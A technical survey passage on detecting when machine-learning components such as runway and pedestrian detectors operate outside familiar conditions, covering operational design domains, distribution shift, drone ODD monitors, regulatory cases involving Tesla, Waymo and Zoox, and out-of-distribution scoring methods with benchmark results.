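# Detecting and Displaying Unfamiliar Operating Conditions in Learned Systems

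## What it means for a learned system to be outside familiar conditions

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera image, a network that marks suspicious patches on a medical scan, and a language model that answers typed questions. Such components tend to work well on inputs like those in their training data and less predictably on others, but their output often looks the same either way. Runtime monitoring is a field of safety engineering and machine learning that aims to detect unreliable outputs while the system is in use. A monitor is a mechanism used to assess whether a component's answer can be trusted, based on its inputs, internal states or outputs as it runs.

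### Failure without a fault light

Much of engineering relies on parts with stated limits. A battery, for example, has a permitted temperature range, and a thermometer beside it can trigger a warning. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper, Ryan and McDermid argue that this arrangement depends on two things. Engineers must be able to design the part for the range, and the human operator must understand the surroundings much as the designers did and be able to step in when those surroundings change. In their view, neither holds for an autonomous system built on machine learning. They show a photograph in which an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, a hazard few engineers would think to list.

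A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, computes a score for each from whatever pixels it receives, and a normalising step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Given a picture of a frog, an example from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), it returns cat or dog because it has no other outputs. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem on a road. Cityscapes, a well-known set of street scenes for training driving networks, has no class for dogs. When a dog crosses in front of a car whose network learned from Cityscapes, every label the network can give the dog's pixels is wrong.

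The confidence number sometimes drops on a strange input, but it may not. Ferreira and colleagues name overconfidence as one of four properties that make these models hard to certify. The other three are that nobody writes a full specification for them, so no document defines where they stop working; that engineers can hardly trace how a model reached a prediction; and that images have too many dimensions for anyone to test all the permitted conditions.

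### Named modes and unnamed regimes

An aircraft autopilot also behaves differently at different times, but its designers named each mode and put the names on a panel, the flight mode annunciator. According to the reference article *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, most systems show active modes in green and armed modes, which are waiting for a trigger, in white or blue. For example, when an aircraft is holding a heading until it meets a runway's radio beam, the panel shows HDG (heading) as active and LOC (localizer) as armed. LOC turns green when the aircraft meets the beam.

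Pilots still lose track of what mode the automation is in. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) distinguish a mode error, which is an action that suits one mode while the device is in another, from mode awareness, the wider ability to follow and anticipate what the automation does. Mode awareness matters more once the automation can change modes without a command. In their account of the 1990 crash at Bangalore, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. The autopilot was then in its altitude-acquisition phase, so the selection also switched it to OPEN DESCENT, a mode in which the engines idle and the pitch of the nose alone controls speed. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with idling engines.

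*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) defines mode confusion as a discrepancy between the operator's mental model of the machine and the machine's actual state. It repeats a list from Leveson and colleagues of design flaws that lead to it, including mode changes that nobody commanded, behaviour that is the same in all but one or a few modes, and missing feedback that the mode has changed.

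A learned component has regimes in a loose sense, since it is nearly always right on some kinds of input and often wrong on others. It runs the same arithmetic on the same weights in every regime, so nothing inside it switches when the input passes from one kind to another. No designer named the regimes, and nobody can draw the border between them. Dusk or a wet lens can change the regime without any command from the operator. A driver who has watched a car hold its lane for an hour can therefore be quite wrong about which regime it is in now, and the car has no indicator that would reveal the mistake.

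In aviation, the source of this analogy, naming the modes does not by itself solve the problem. ACT ARC, a committee on air-carrier training that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration, holds that understanding a mode's consequences and anticipating the next mode matter more to mode awareness than calling out the mode. In a separate recommendation, ACT ARC wants pilots to demonstrate that they can select, interpret and anticipate the normal modes and correct an unexpected one. No instructor can write that syllabus for a neural network, because there is no list of regimes to teach.

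### Three borders that do not coincide

"Outside familiar conditions" can mean at least three things, and a landing aircraft shows the difference well. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a network that finds the runway in a camera image, so that software can work out the aircraft's position from it. (They also ran monitors on this task, with results that belong with the setting of alarm thresholds.)

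The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of declared conditions for which designers built a system or component. The idea comes from driving, where it covers conditions such as road type, weather and time of day, and the European aviation regulator EASA has since applied it to the learned component itself. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues require clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone of permitted approaches. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, with a downward path angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and a lateral angle of up to 4 degrees to either side. There are also limits on roll, pitch and yaw.

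The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training examples came. An input that could plausibly have come from it is in-distribution, and any other is out-of-distribution (OOD). It is good practice to gather training data that matches the ODD, but the two can differ. For example, more than a third of the training images in the public dataset that Dario and colleagues used lay outside the cone, and the researchers removed those images.

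The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is acceptably accurate. Guérin and colleagues write it as D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where X is the set of all possible inputs, f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor outputs 0 for every input in D_f and 1 for every other input. Retraining the network changes D_f, and therefore the perfect monitor, even when the operational design domain (ODD) and the task stay the same. When the answer is a box around a runway, someone must also decide how closely the box has to match the real runway to count as correct.

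| Landing image | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Inside the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 6 degrees to the side, clear picture | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Permitted approach, overexposed picture | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Permitted approach, ordinary picture, runway box in the wrong place | Yes | Yes | No |

Position and attitude sensors alone can detect the sideways approach. The same sensors give normal readings during the overexposed approach, which only a check on the image can detect. Neither check would flag the ordinary picture. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a training set often contains such cases, examples that the finished classifier gets wrong, so even data that is familiar in the strictest sense can lie outside the model scope.

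Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to distinguish inputs outside the ODD from gaps inside it. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may never learn it from a handful of pictures. A network can also fail to learn a sign because engineers tuned the training for the best overall score rather than for performance on each sign. More pictures would help with the rare sign, but fixing this last gap requires a change in the training.

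The border around the training distribution is the vaguest of the three. Guérin and colleagues observe that when an image is brightened step by step, there is no single step at which it clearly stops being in-distribution. On a strict reading, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. They mention a clearer definition, under which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen value. This definition can help reveal a slow decline over weeks of operation, but it applies to sets of images, and a pilot needs to know whether the current image is OOD.

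They conclude that researchers should grade monitors by the model errors they catch and treat resemblance to training data as a rough proxy. Dario and colleagues accept the distinction but keep all three borders. Whether an input lies in the model scope depends on the correct answer, which the component is meant to supply. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns how to grade a monitor afterwards on labelled data and the second concerns what information a monitor can use in flight. Dario and colleagues do not consider correct answers outside the ODD, since inputs from outside it should never reach the model. That seems right for a safety argument, which covers only the declared conditions.

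*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features its final stage relies on. Those features can be absent even when the image looks valid and the network outputs a confident number. Guérin and colleagues use a nearly identical term, but they define scope by whether the model's answer was right rather than by how the model reached it.

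### Shifts in appearance and shifts in content

Inputs drift away from the training data in two broad ways. In a covariate shift, their appearance changes but the relation between input and correct answer does not. Hodge and colleagues describe this as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, without a change in p(y|x), the distribution of correct labels for a given input. The standard example is a camera network trained on daytime pictures and used at night. Other causes include blurred lenses, heavier rain than anyone planned for, and a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. The overexposed runway is also a covariate shift, since the runway itself has not moved.

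A semantic shift is a change in content. Dario and colleagues include new classes of object, new attributes of known classes and unusual combinations of familiar things. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of an overturned truck and of people in winter coats seen by a pedestrian detector trained in summer. They treat wholly new classes, like the dog on the road, separately as novelty, because the model cannot be right about them, whereas it may still recognise a pedestrian in a coat.

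Hodge and colleagues divide semantic shift differently, into label shift and concept shift. In a label shift, the mix of labels p(y) changes, for instance because a new class appears, while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. In a concept shift, the definition of a label changes, so p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. A monitor that uses only inputs therefore cannot detect a pure concept shift.

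The distinction matters in practice because crude measurements detect only one kind of shift. Brightness or noise statistics can reveal a failing sensor or a change in the light, but they are of little use for detecting an overturned truck, whose image is as sharp and well lit as any other. A shift of either kind does not prove that the component is failing, so the model scope remains a separate question.

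### From measurement to fallback

Detecting an unfamiliar input is only the first of several steps. Suppose the landing system has a monitor for image brightness. The monitor measures the brightness of a frame and computes a score, which is the distance from the usual brightness in training. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. A display shows the alarm, and the pilot responds by replacing the untrusted output with a fallback, such as flying by other instruments or breaking off the approach. Some systems start the fallback automatically when the score exceeds the threshold, without involving a person.

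A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm when the component is working acceptably, or miss a case when the component is not. Both definitions depend on whether the component was right, not on whether the input was strange, so an alarm on an overexposed frame in which the network found the runway is a false alarm. Researchers who grade monitors on OOD detection would count that same alarm as a success, so error rates from the two approaches are not comparable. A false alarm takes away a correct answer that the system could have used, while a miss lets a possibly dangerous answer through.

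A monitor can measure the wrong thing, as when position sensors are the only check on an overexposed image. A more elaborate monitor uses a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks trained on the same data may not learn the same features, so the second network may accurately rebuild an image that the first gets wrong.

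A score fails when it ranks inputs in the wrong order. If an unusual but harmless image scores higher than an ordinary image that the model gets wrong, no threshold can stop only the second image. A low threshold stops both, a middling one stops only the harmless image, and a high one lets both pass. When the ranking is roughly right, moving the threshold trades false alarms against misses, so somebody has to choose where to set it. Hodge and colleagues want that choice written down as a specific false-positive rate at a specific true-positive rate, instead of a request for "a robust OOD detector".

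An alarm can sound and still go unnoticed because another alarm masks it. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) therefore ask that a signal stand out from both its background and the other signals around it. They add that data need context. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate may be below a hospital's alarm limit and set the alarm off constantly. If the display also shows the runner's normal rate, staff can see that the limit is wrong for this patient. Ryan and McDermid recount that in the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, the automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, but gave the distracted safety driver no warning at all.

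People who notice an alarm may respond too late, not know what it means, or ignore it after too many false alarms. Sarter and Woods found that the demands of tracking automation were concentrated at the busiest moments, when crews have the least attention to spare. An unfamiliar scene in front of a camera is likely to come at a busy moment too.

The fallback has to suit the cause. A backup camera helps when the first camera has a dirty lens, but it doesn't help with a new kind of object, such as the dog, because it shows the same object to the same network. For new kinds of object, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any recovery that relies on getting a better answer. A fallback can also be too cautious. A car that came to a full stop for everything its laser senses would be of little use. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop, so its fallback has to be another way of flying.

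## Checking the declared operating conditions

The simplest monitor for a learned component compares sensor readings with the declared conditions of the operational design domain (ODD), without inspecting the component itself, and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside them. To build one, engineers list the conditions, give each a measurable limit, find a sensor for it, write the rule, and set it to trigger early enough for someone to act. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have worked through most of these steps on a small drone.

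### From a list of conditions to a rule

Published standards supply the headings for the list. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions in an ODD, along with the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO 34503 gives such a list a structure, which Torens, Gupta and colleagues adapted to drones in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (2024). Their model has a branch for the environment (weather, airborne particles, radio links, light), one for static things such as landing pads and trees, and one for moving things, including the drone itself. Rainfall, for example, is divided into named grades from none to cloudburst, each with its own numerical values.

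EASA's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) for aviation covers how values are distributed within a range as well as the limits of the range, and it allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. EASA also separates the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain (OD) of the whole system. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) defines both for a drone that stands in for an air taxi. An onboard network searches the camera image for people on the landing site, and the drone must break off the landing if the network finds any.

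| Condition | Limit for the aircraft (OD) | Limit for the person detector (ODD) | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Size of a person in pixels |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Motion blur |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Outline of a person |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield, depending on the phase of the mission | Plain, consistent background |

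A drone at 70 metres is within its own limits but outside the detector's. The researchers set the detector's limits from their available training data and engineering judgement, so this ODD largely describes their training images.

In the 2024 method, an engineer enters the ODD in a graphical editor, which exports it as a text file. For altitude, the file contains a lower bound of 20 metres and an upper bound of 50, with warning bounds at 25 and 45. A script turns each bound into a trigger in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. A trigger consists of a condition and a message, such as "alt lower bound exceeded". The same specification can run on the aircraft or check a recorded flight.

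Connecting the rule to a sensor is the awkward part. The drone's autopilot writes dozens of log files, and an engineer has to work out by hand which entry corresponds to which item in the ODD. The log records altitude in millimetres above sea level, whereas the ODD's limits are in metres above the ground. The triggers in the published example fire below 200 and above 230, which are apparently the original limits plus 180 metres for the height of the airfield. Torens and colleagues also suggest treating the first altitude in the log as zero, which is safe only if the recording starts on the ground, at the level of the landing site. A mistake here would make the monitor check the wrong height without producing an error message.

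For pitch and roll, one of the two log files the researchers name contains attitude setpoints. A setpoint is normally the angle the autopilot commanded, which may differ from the aircraft's actual angle. A gust could tilt the camera well past 10 degrees while the setpoint stayed at zero.

The researchers tested the generated rules on logs from real drone flights, where the altitude trigger fired, and on simulated Boeing 737 flights, where a script deliberately pushed the aircraft past its limits. Both trials confirm that an alarm sounds when a value crosses a threshold, but they do not show that the detector gets worse at that threshold, which a pilot would care about far more.

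In their 2025 work, Torens and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind in flight. It builds on runtime assurance, in which a safety monitor watches a complex function and switches to a simpler recovery function when the outputs become dangerous. They extended the monitoring to the function's inputs, with separate sub-monitors for different conditions. During the flights, puppets stood in for people on the landing site, and the drone broke off its approach. They conclude from the flights that ODD monitoring can support both performance and safety. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one demonstrator over one airfield in good daylight.

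### Seeing an exit coming

An alarm that fires at the limit may come too late. The warning bounds in the drone's file add a margin of five metres, which a drone descending at 2 metres per second crosses in two and a half seconds. A fixed margin also gives less time the faster the aircraft approaches the limit. A better rule would fire the alarm when the predicted altitude at the end of the response, h − vτ, drops below 20 metres, where h is the current altitude, v the rate of descent and τ the time the response needs. With v at 2 metres per second and τ at five seconds, the alarm would fire at 30 metres. When a person must take over, τ depends on how long people need to respond, which the experiments on handover address.

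Altitude changes smoothly, so it is easy to project. Fog banks and low sun are harder to predict, because no single reading tracks their approach. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) therefore learn the monitor instead of writing it by hand. Their monitor uses a sequence of runtime observations to predict whether the system is about to leave its ODD. They define the ODD as the conditions under which using the learned component does not endanger the system. Their method does not require inspecting the component's internals or guessing its limits in advance.

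They train the monitor with counterexample-guided refinement. In general, this procedure proposes a monitor, searches for situations where its prediction is wrong, adds them to the examples and fits a new monitor. They combine this with conformance testing, which checks by trial whether a candidate agrees with how the system behaves. They evaluated the approach on a driving case.

A search for counterexamples needs many runs that end badly, and a simulator is the natural place to get them. The simulator's gaps then become gaps in the monitor's training data. If simulated fog is uniformly grey, for example, the data does not include fog lit up by oncoming headlights. A learned monitor also has operating conditions of its own. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, exclude neural networks from their method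 because a neural monitor would need its own ODD.

### Drawing the border from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, start from records of past operation. Each record is a point x_i in a space whose axes are conditions such as altitude and speed. Around each point they place a smooth bump, α_i(x), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the bumps into one score:

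α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − α_i(x))

If two records each contribute 0.5 at a new condition x, the score there is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The bumps are wide enough to bridge the gaps between records that lie close together, and narrow around isolated records. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold ζ. The researchers set ζ using held-out records, so that the monitor should wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of future records from the same source. If they also have examples of forbidden conditions, the procedure shrinks the bumps that contribute most at those points until the score there is below a fixed cap.

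This method handles combinations of conditions that a table of limits cannot express. Separate limits on altitude and speed allow every combination within them, including a fast, low pass that may be a bad idea. To test the method, the researchers removed a region from a set of aircraft collision-avoidance data and compared their method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the records. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the removed region. Their method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when it was given points from the region as forbidden examples.

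The method is cautious, sometimes very cautious. The researchers built ODDs for two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one vertical and one horizontal, from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. They then tested each ODD on a million points, checking the results against the system's true limits, which they already knew. With ζ set for 10% wrong exclusions, more than 99% of the accepted points were inside the true limits. But the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the vertical system's limits and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. Half of the test points were spread over the whole permitted range, including large parts that no recorded flight had visited. In service, most conditions would presumably resemble the records, and the method would wrongly exclude closer to 10%.

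A more basic limitation is that the recorded data determine the border of the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a dangerous condition in the records therefore falls inside the ODD, while a harmless one that nobody recorded falls outside. They have not tested what happens when conditions shift between development and use. They offer the method as support for experts, and it looks useful in that role, particularly because the score declines gradually and could trigger several levels of warning before conditions reach the border.

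### Conditions that no sensor reports

An ODD can include conditions that are hard to detect with a sensor, such as cobblestone as distinct from concrete, cloudiness, or an "urban environment". Engineers can sometimes define such a condition by combining simpler measurements. For example, a statement in one ODD language defines light rain as droplets below a certain size and a rain rate below a certain value. Engineers can also get weather data from an outside service, though a regional report may be wrong for a particular street.

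When neither works, Torens and colleagues conclude that the system cannot safely use the learned component, because part of the ODD cannot be determined. The same holds when a sensor breaks during the flight, so the monitor must also check its own sensors. The rule is sound but demanding, and it gives engineers a reason to leave inconvenient conditions out of the ODD. The four-line ODD in the 2024 drone study omits time of day and image brightness, although the researchers say both would belong in it.

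A condition that is easy to measure may be a poor substitute for what affects the network. Altitude matters to the person detector because it sets how many pixels a person covers, but a small child at 45 metres may cover fewer than an adult at 55. Speed stands in for blur, which also depends on exposure time and therefore on the light. The geofence stands in for a plain background, but someone may park a lorry on the grass inside it.

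The 2025 drone monitor partly closes this gap by measuring brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how disordered the picture is) directly from the image. The monitor uses fixed limits on these values to remove very dark or badly blurred frames, and a second check compares the values with their distribution in the training images. Neither check helps much with new content, such as the overturned truck.

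### Tesla's degradation detection

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. vehicle safety regulator, is investigating a monitor of this kind that ordinary drivers depend on. It is part of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver must watch the road and step in when needed. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what it calls a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. In effect, the system monitors one operating condition, visibility, with the driver as the fallback.

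NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the first stage of its investigation, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The summary does not specify how many crashes involved each failure. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

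Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla did not say the update would have prevented those three, and it claimed no effect on the other six. The count of nine may be low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that, in NHTSA's view, could have led to under-reporting. The count also can't be converted into a miss rate, because nobody has published how often FSD met glare or dust and warned the driver in good time.

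On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. In its opening document, the agency raised the estimated number of vehicles from 2.4 million to 3.2 million and added six recent incidents to study. It also extended its concern to the updated detection system.

A letter of July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), breaks the warning into intervals and asks Tesla for the length of each:

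- from the moment an obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

Comparing these intervals is a good way to analyse such a monitor. A long first interval points to the cameras or the software that interprets their images. A long third interval means the system had detected the problem but had not yet alerted the driver. The letter also includes a question about which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

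The regulator also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and what tests Tesla ran. A silent alert can reach only a driver who is looking at the screen. The regulator requests information on every change since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, including any resulting increase in missed detections. It evidently wants to find out whether Tesla accepted more missed detections in exchange for fewer false alarms, and no public information has answered that so far.

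The letter also quotes public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they match what the system can do. A claim like this declares no limits, so a monitor of declared conditions has nothing to check against.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A news search in early October found no reply and no further action by the regulator, though Tesla may have replied confidentially, as the letter allows.

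### Cars that detected the hazard and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the defect as software that may let the vehicle slow and then drive into standing water. Unlike the glare in the Tesla investigation, the hazard was detected, but the software lacked a rule to stop the car in response, so a better water sensor would not have helped.

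Waymo's interim remedy, applied to all 3,791 vehicles on the same day, narrowed the ODD without changing that rule. Weather restrictions and map changes now limit when and where the cars drive, to avoid faster roads that are likely to flood. The people who plan the fleet's operations now make the decision, instead of the car when it reaches the water. This remedy is quick to put in place, but it keeps cars off some roads that turn out to be dry, and it depends on someone predicting the flood. In May 2026 Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

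The same series of events can include both failures to detect a condition and failures to act on it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

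The software remedy, which Waymo began to install in June, addresses both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, so the car can respond to a weak signal before it is certain. Because the Phoenix closures were planned, Waymo also changed its operations to identify such zones beforehand.

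Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 robotaxis in July 2026 after a detection failure, as Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that met heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under guidance from a remote operator. Zoox released new software to its vehicles on 15 July and says it knows of no other event of this kind.

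One event in a small fleet is weak evidence of how often the software fails in smoke. But the regulator had already described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* reports that the regulator's head called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a functional insufficiency and refused to treat it as an edge case. On that view, engineers should plan for smoke-filled streets before deploying any cars.

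## Scoring how far an input lies from the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is meant to rise as an input looks less like the training data. It can therefore catch hazards that a check on declared conditions would miss because nobody thought to list them. Some scores use only the raw image, while others use the network's output or intermediate features. Researchers developed most of these scores for image classifiers, so most of the evidence concerns photographs.

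### Scores from the image alone

The crudest scores use simple properties of the image. The drone monitor of Torens and colleagues includes a check that compares an image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy with those of the training images. Dario and colleagues adapted this check for their runway detector. They fitted a beta distribution to the training values of each property and cut off its extremes at a chosen quantile, such as 1%. The monitor rejects a new frame if any of its four values lies beyond the cut-off for that property.

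The monitor flags a frame if any of the four tests finds an extreme value, so their false alarms add up. If each test flags 1% of familiar frames, together they may flag up to 4%. The monitor also checks each property separately, so it accepts an odd combination of values if each value is ordinary by itself.

Reconstruction error uses the whole picture. If an autoencoder, the second network that compresses and rebuilds images, turns an image x into x̂, the score is the squared difference between the two, summed over all pixels:

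s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

A network trained to reconstruct only pictures of runways may also reconstruct a flooded field well, even though it should do so badly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested a related model, an image generator trained to remove noise from the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. They added noise to close-up pictures of textures, which the generator had never seen, and it often restored them accurately. The generator's loss was a very poor out-of-distribution score for the textures but a reasonably good one for wildlife photographs.

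### Scores from the network's output

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax converts the logit f_i(x) of class i into the probability e^{f_i(x)} / Σ_j e^{f_j(x)}. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities, and a monitor using it treats a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016, and it needs almost no extra computation.

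Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the logits (10, 7) for one image and (4, 1) for another. The difference is 3 for both images, so both get a top probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. Softmax discards the information that both logits are much lower for the second image.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps it:

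E(x) = −T log Σ_i e^(f_i(x)/T)

Here T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the log-sum-exp (the logarithm of the summed exponentials) is 10.05 for the first image and 4.05 for the second. The energies are therefore −10.05 and −4.05, and the second image counts as less familiar because its energy is higher. Liu and colleagues also show how softmax removes this difference. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, which is −0.05 for both images (−10.05 + 10 and −4.05 + 4).

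The same pattern appeared in a pair of real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave a top probability of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 for the familiar photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the density of the training data, because training pushes down the energy of familiar images. But the usual training loss, like softmax, depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit of an image changes its energy but not its loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine how high the energy of any image should be. Familiar images do often get larger logits, but that needs to be checked for each network.

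### Scores from the network's features

Just before the logits, the network represents the image as a list of numbers, its feature vector z(x). Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far this vector lies from the training classes. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

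d(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a value 5 units from the mean adds 25 to the score in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

This formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster of the same shape. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this assumption. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the score as the distance from the input's features to their k-th nearest neighbour among the training features. With k above 1, a single unusual training image cannot make a strange input look familiar. The monitor has to store the training features and search them for every new input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detection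 methods, lists this score among those that can increase computing time by orders of magnitude. It also warns that stored features may expose private training data.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines features with logits. The features of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM measures the length r(x) of the part of the feature vector that lies outside those directions, and multiplies it by a constant α to bring it to the scale of the logits. It then treats the result as the logit of an extra, imaginary class and computes that class's softmax probability:

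v(x) = e^(αr(x)) / (e^(αr(x)) + Σ_i e^f_i(x))

If αr is 8, the score is 0.11 for the image with logits (10, 7) and 0.98 for the one with logits (4, 1). The same unexplained remainder therefore gives a much higher score when the ordinary logits are low.

### How researchers grade a score

Researchers evaluate a score by computing it for a mixture of familiar test images and foreign ones, usually from another dataset. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. If two familiar images score 1 and 3 and two foreign images score 2 and 4, the foreign image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. Because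 the area covers every threshold, it does not show how well a monitor works at the one its designers chose.

FPR95 is the share of foreign inputs a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report it. The name is short for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where "positive" means accepted as familiar. If an alarm means rejecting an input as foreign, FPR95 is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A score that does no better than chance has an FPR95 of 95%. The miss and false-alarm rates here depend on whether the input was foreign, not on whether the model's answer was right.

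Zhang and colleagues count foreign inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate of a monitor that catches 95% of foreign inputs. It is not comparable with an FPR@95 that counts familiar inputs as the positives.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank scores differently. When Liu and colleagues used house numbers as the foreign images, energy had a lower FPR95 than MSP (35.6% against 48.5%) but a slightly worse AUROC (0.910 against 0.919).

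### Benchmark results

OpenOOD v1.5 divides images from outside the training distribution into near and far groups. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near images show other everyday objects, and far images show digits, textures or scenery. The table gives AUROC scores from 2023, in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
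| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Virtual-logit matching | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |

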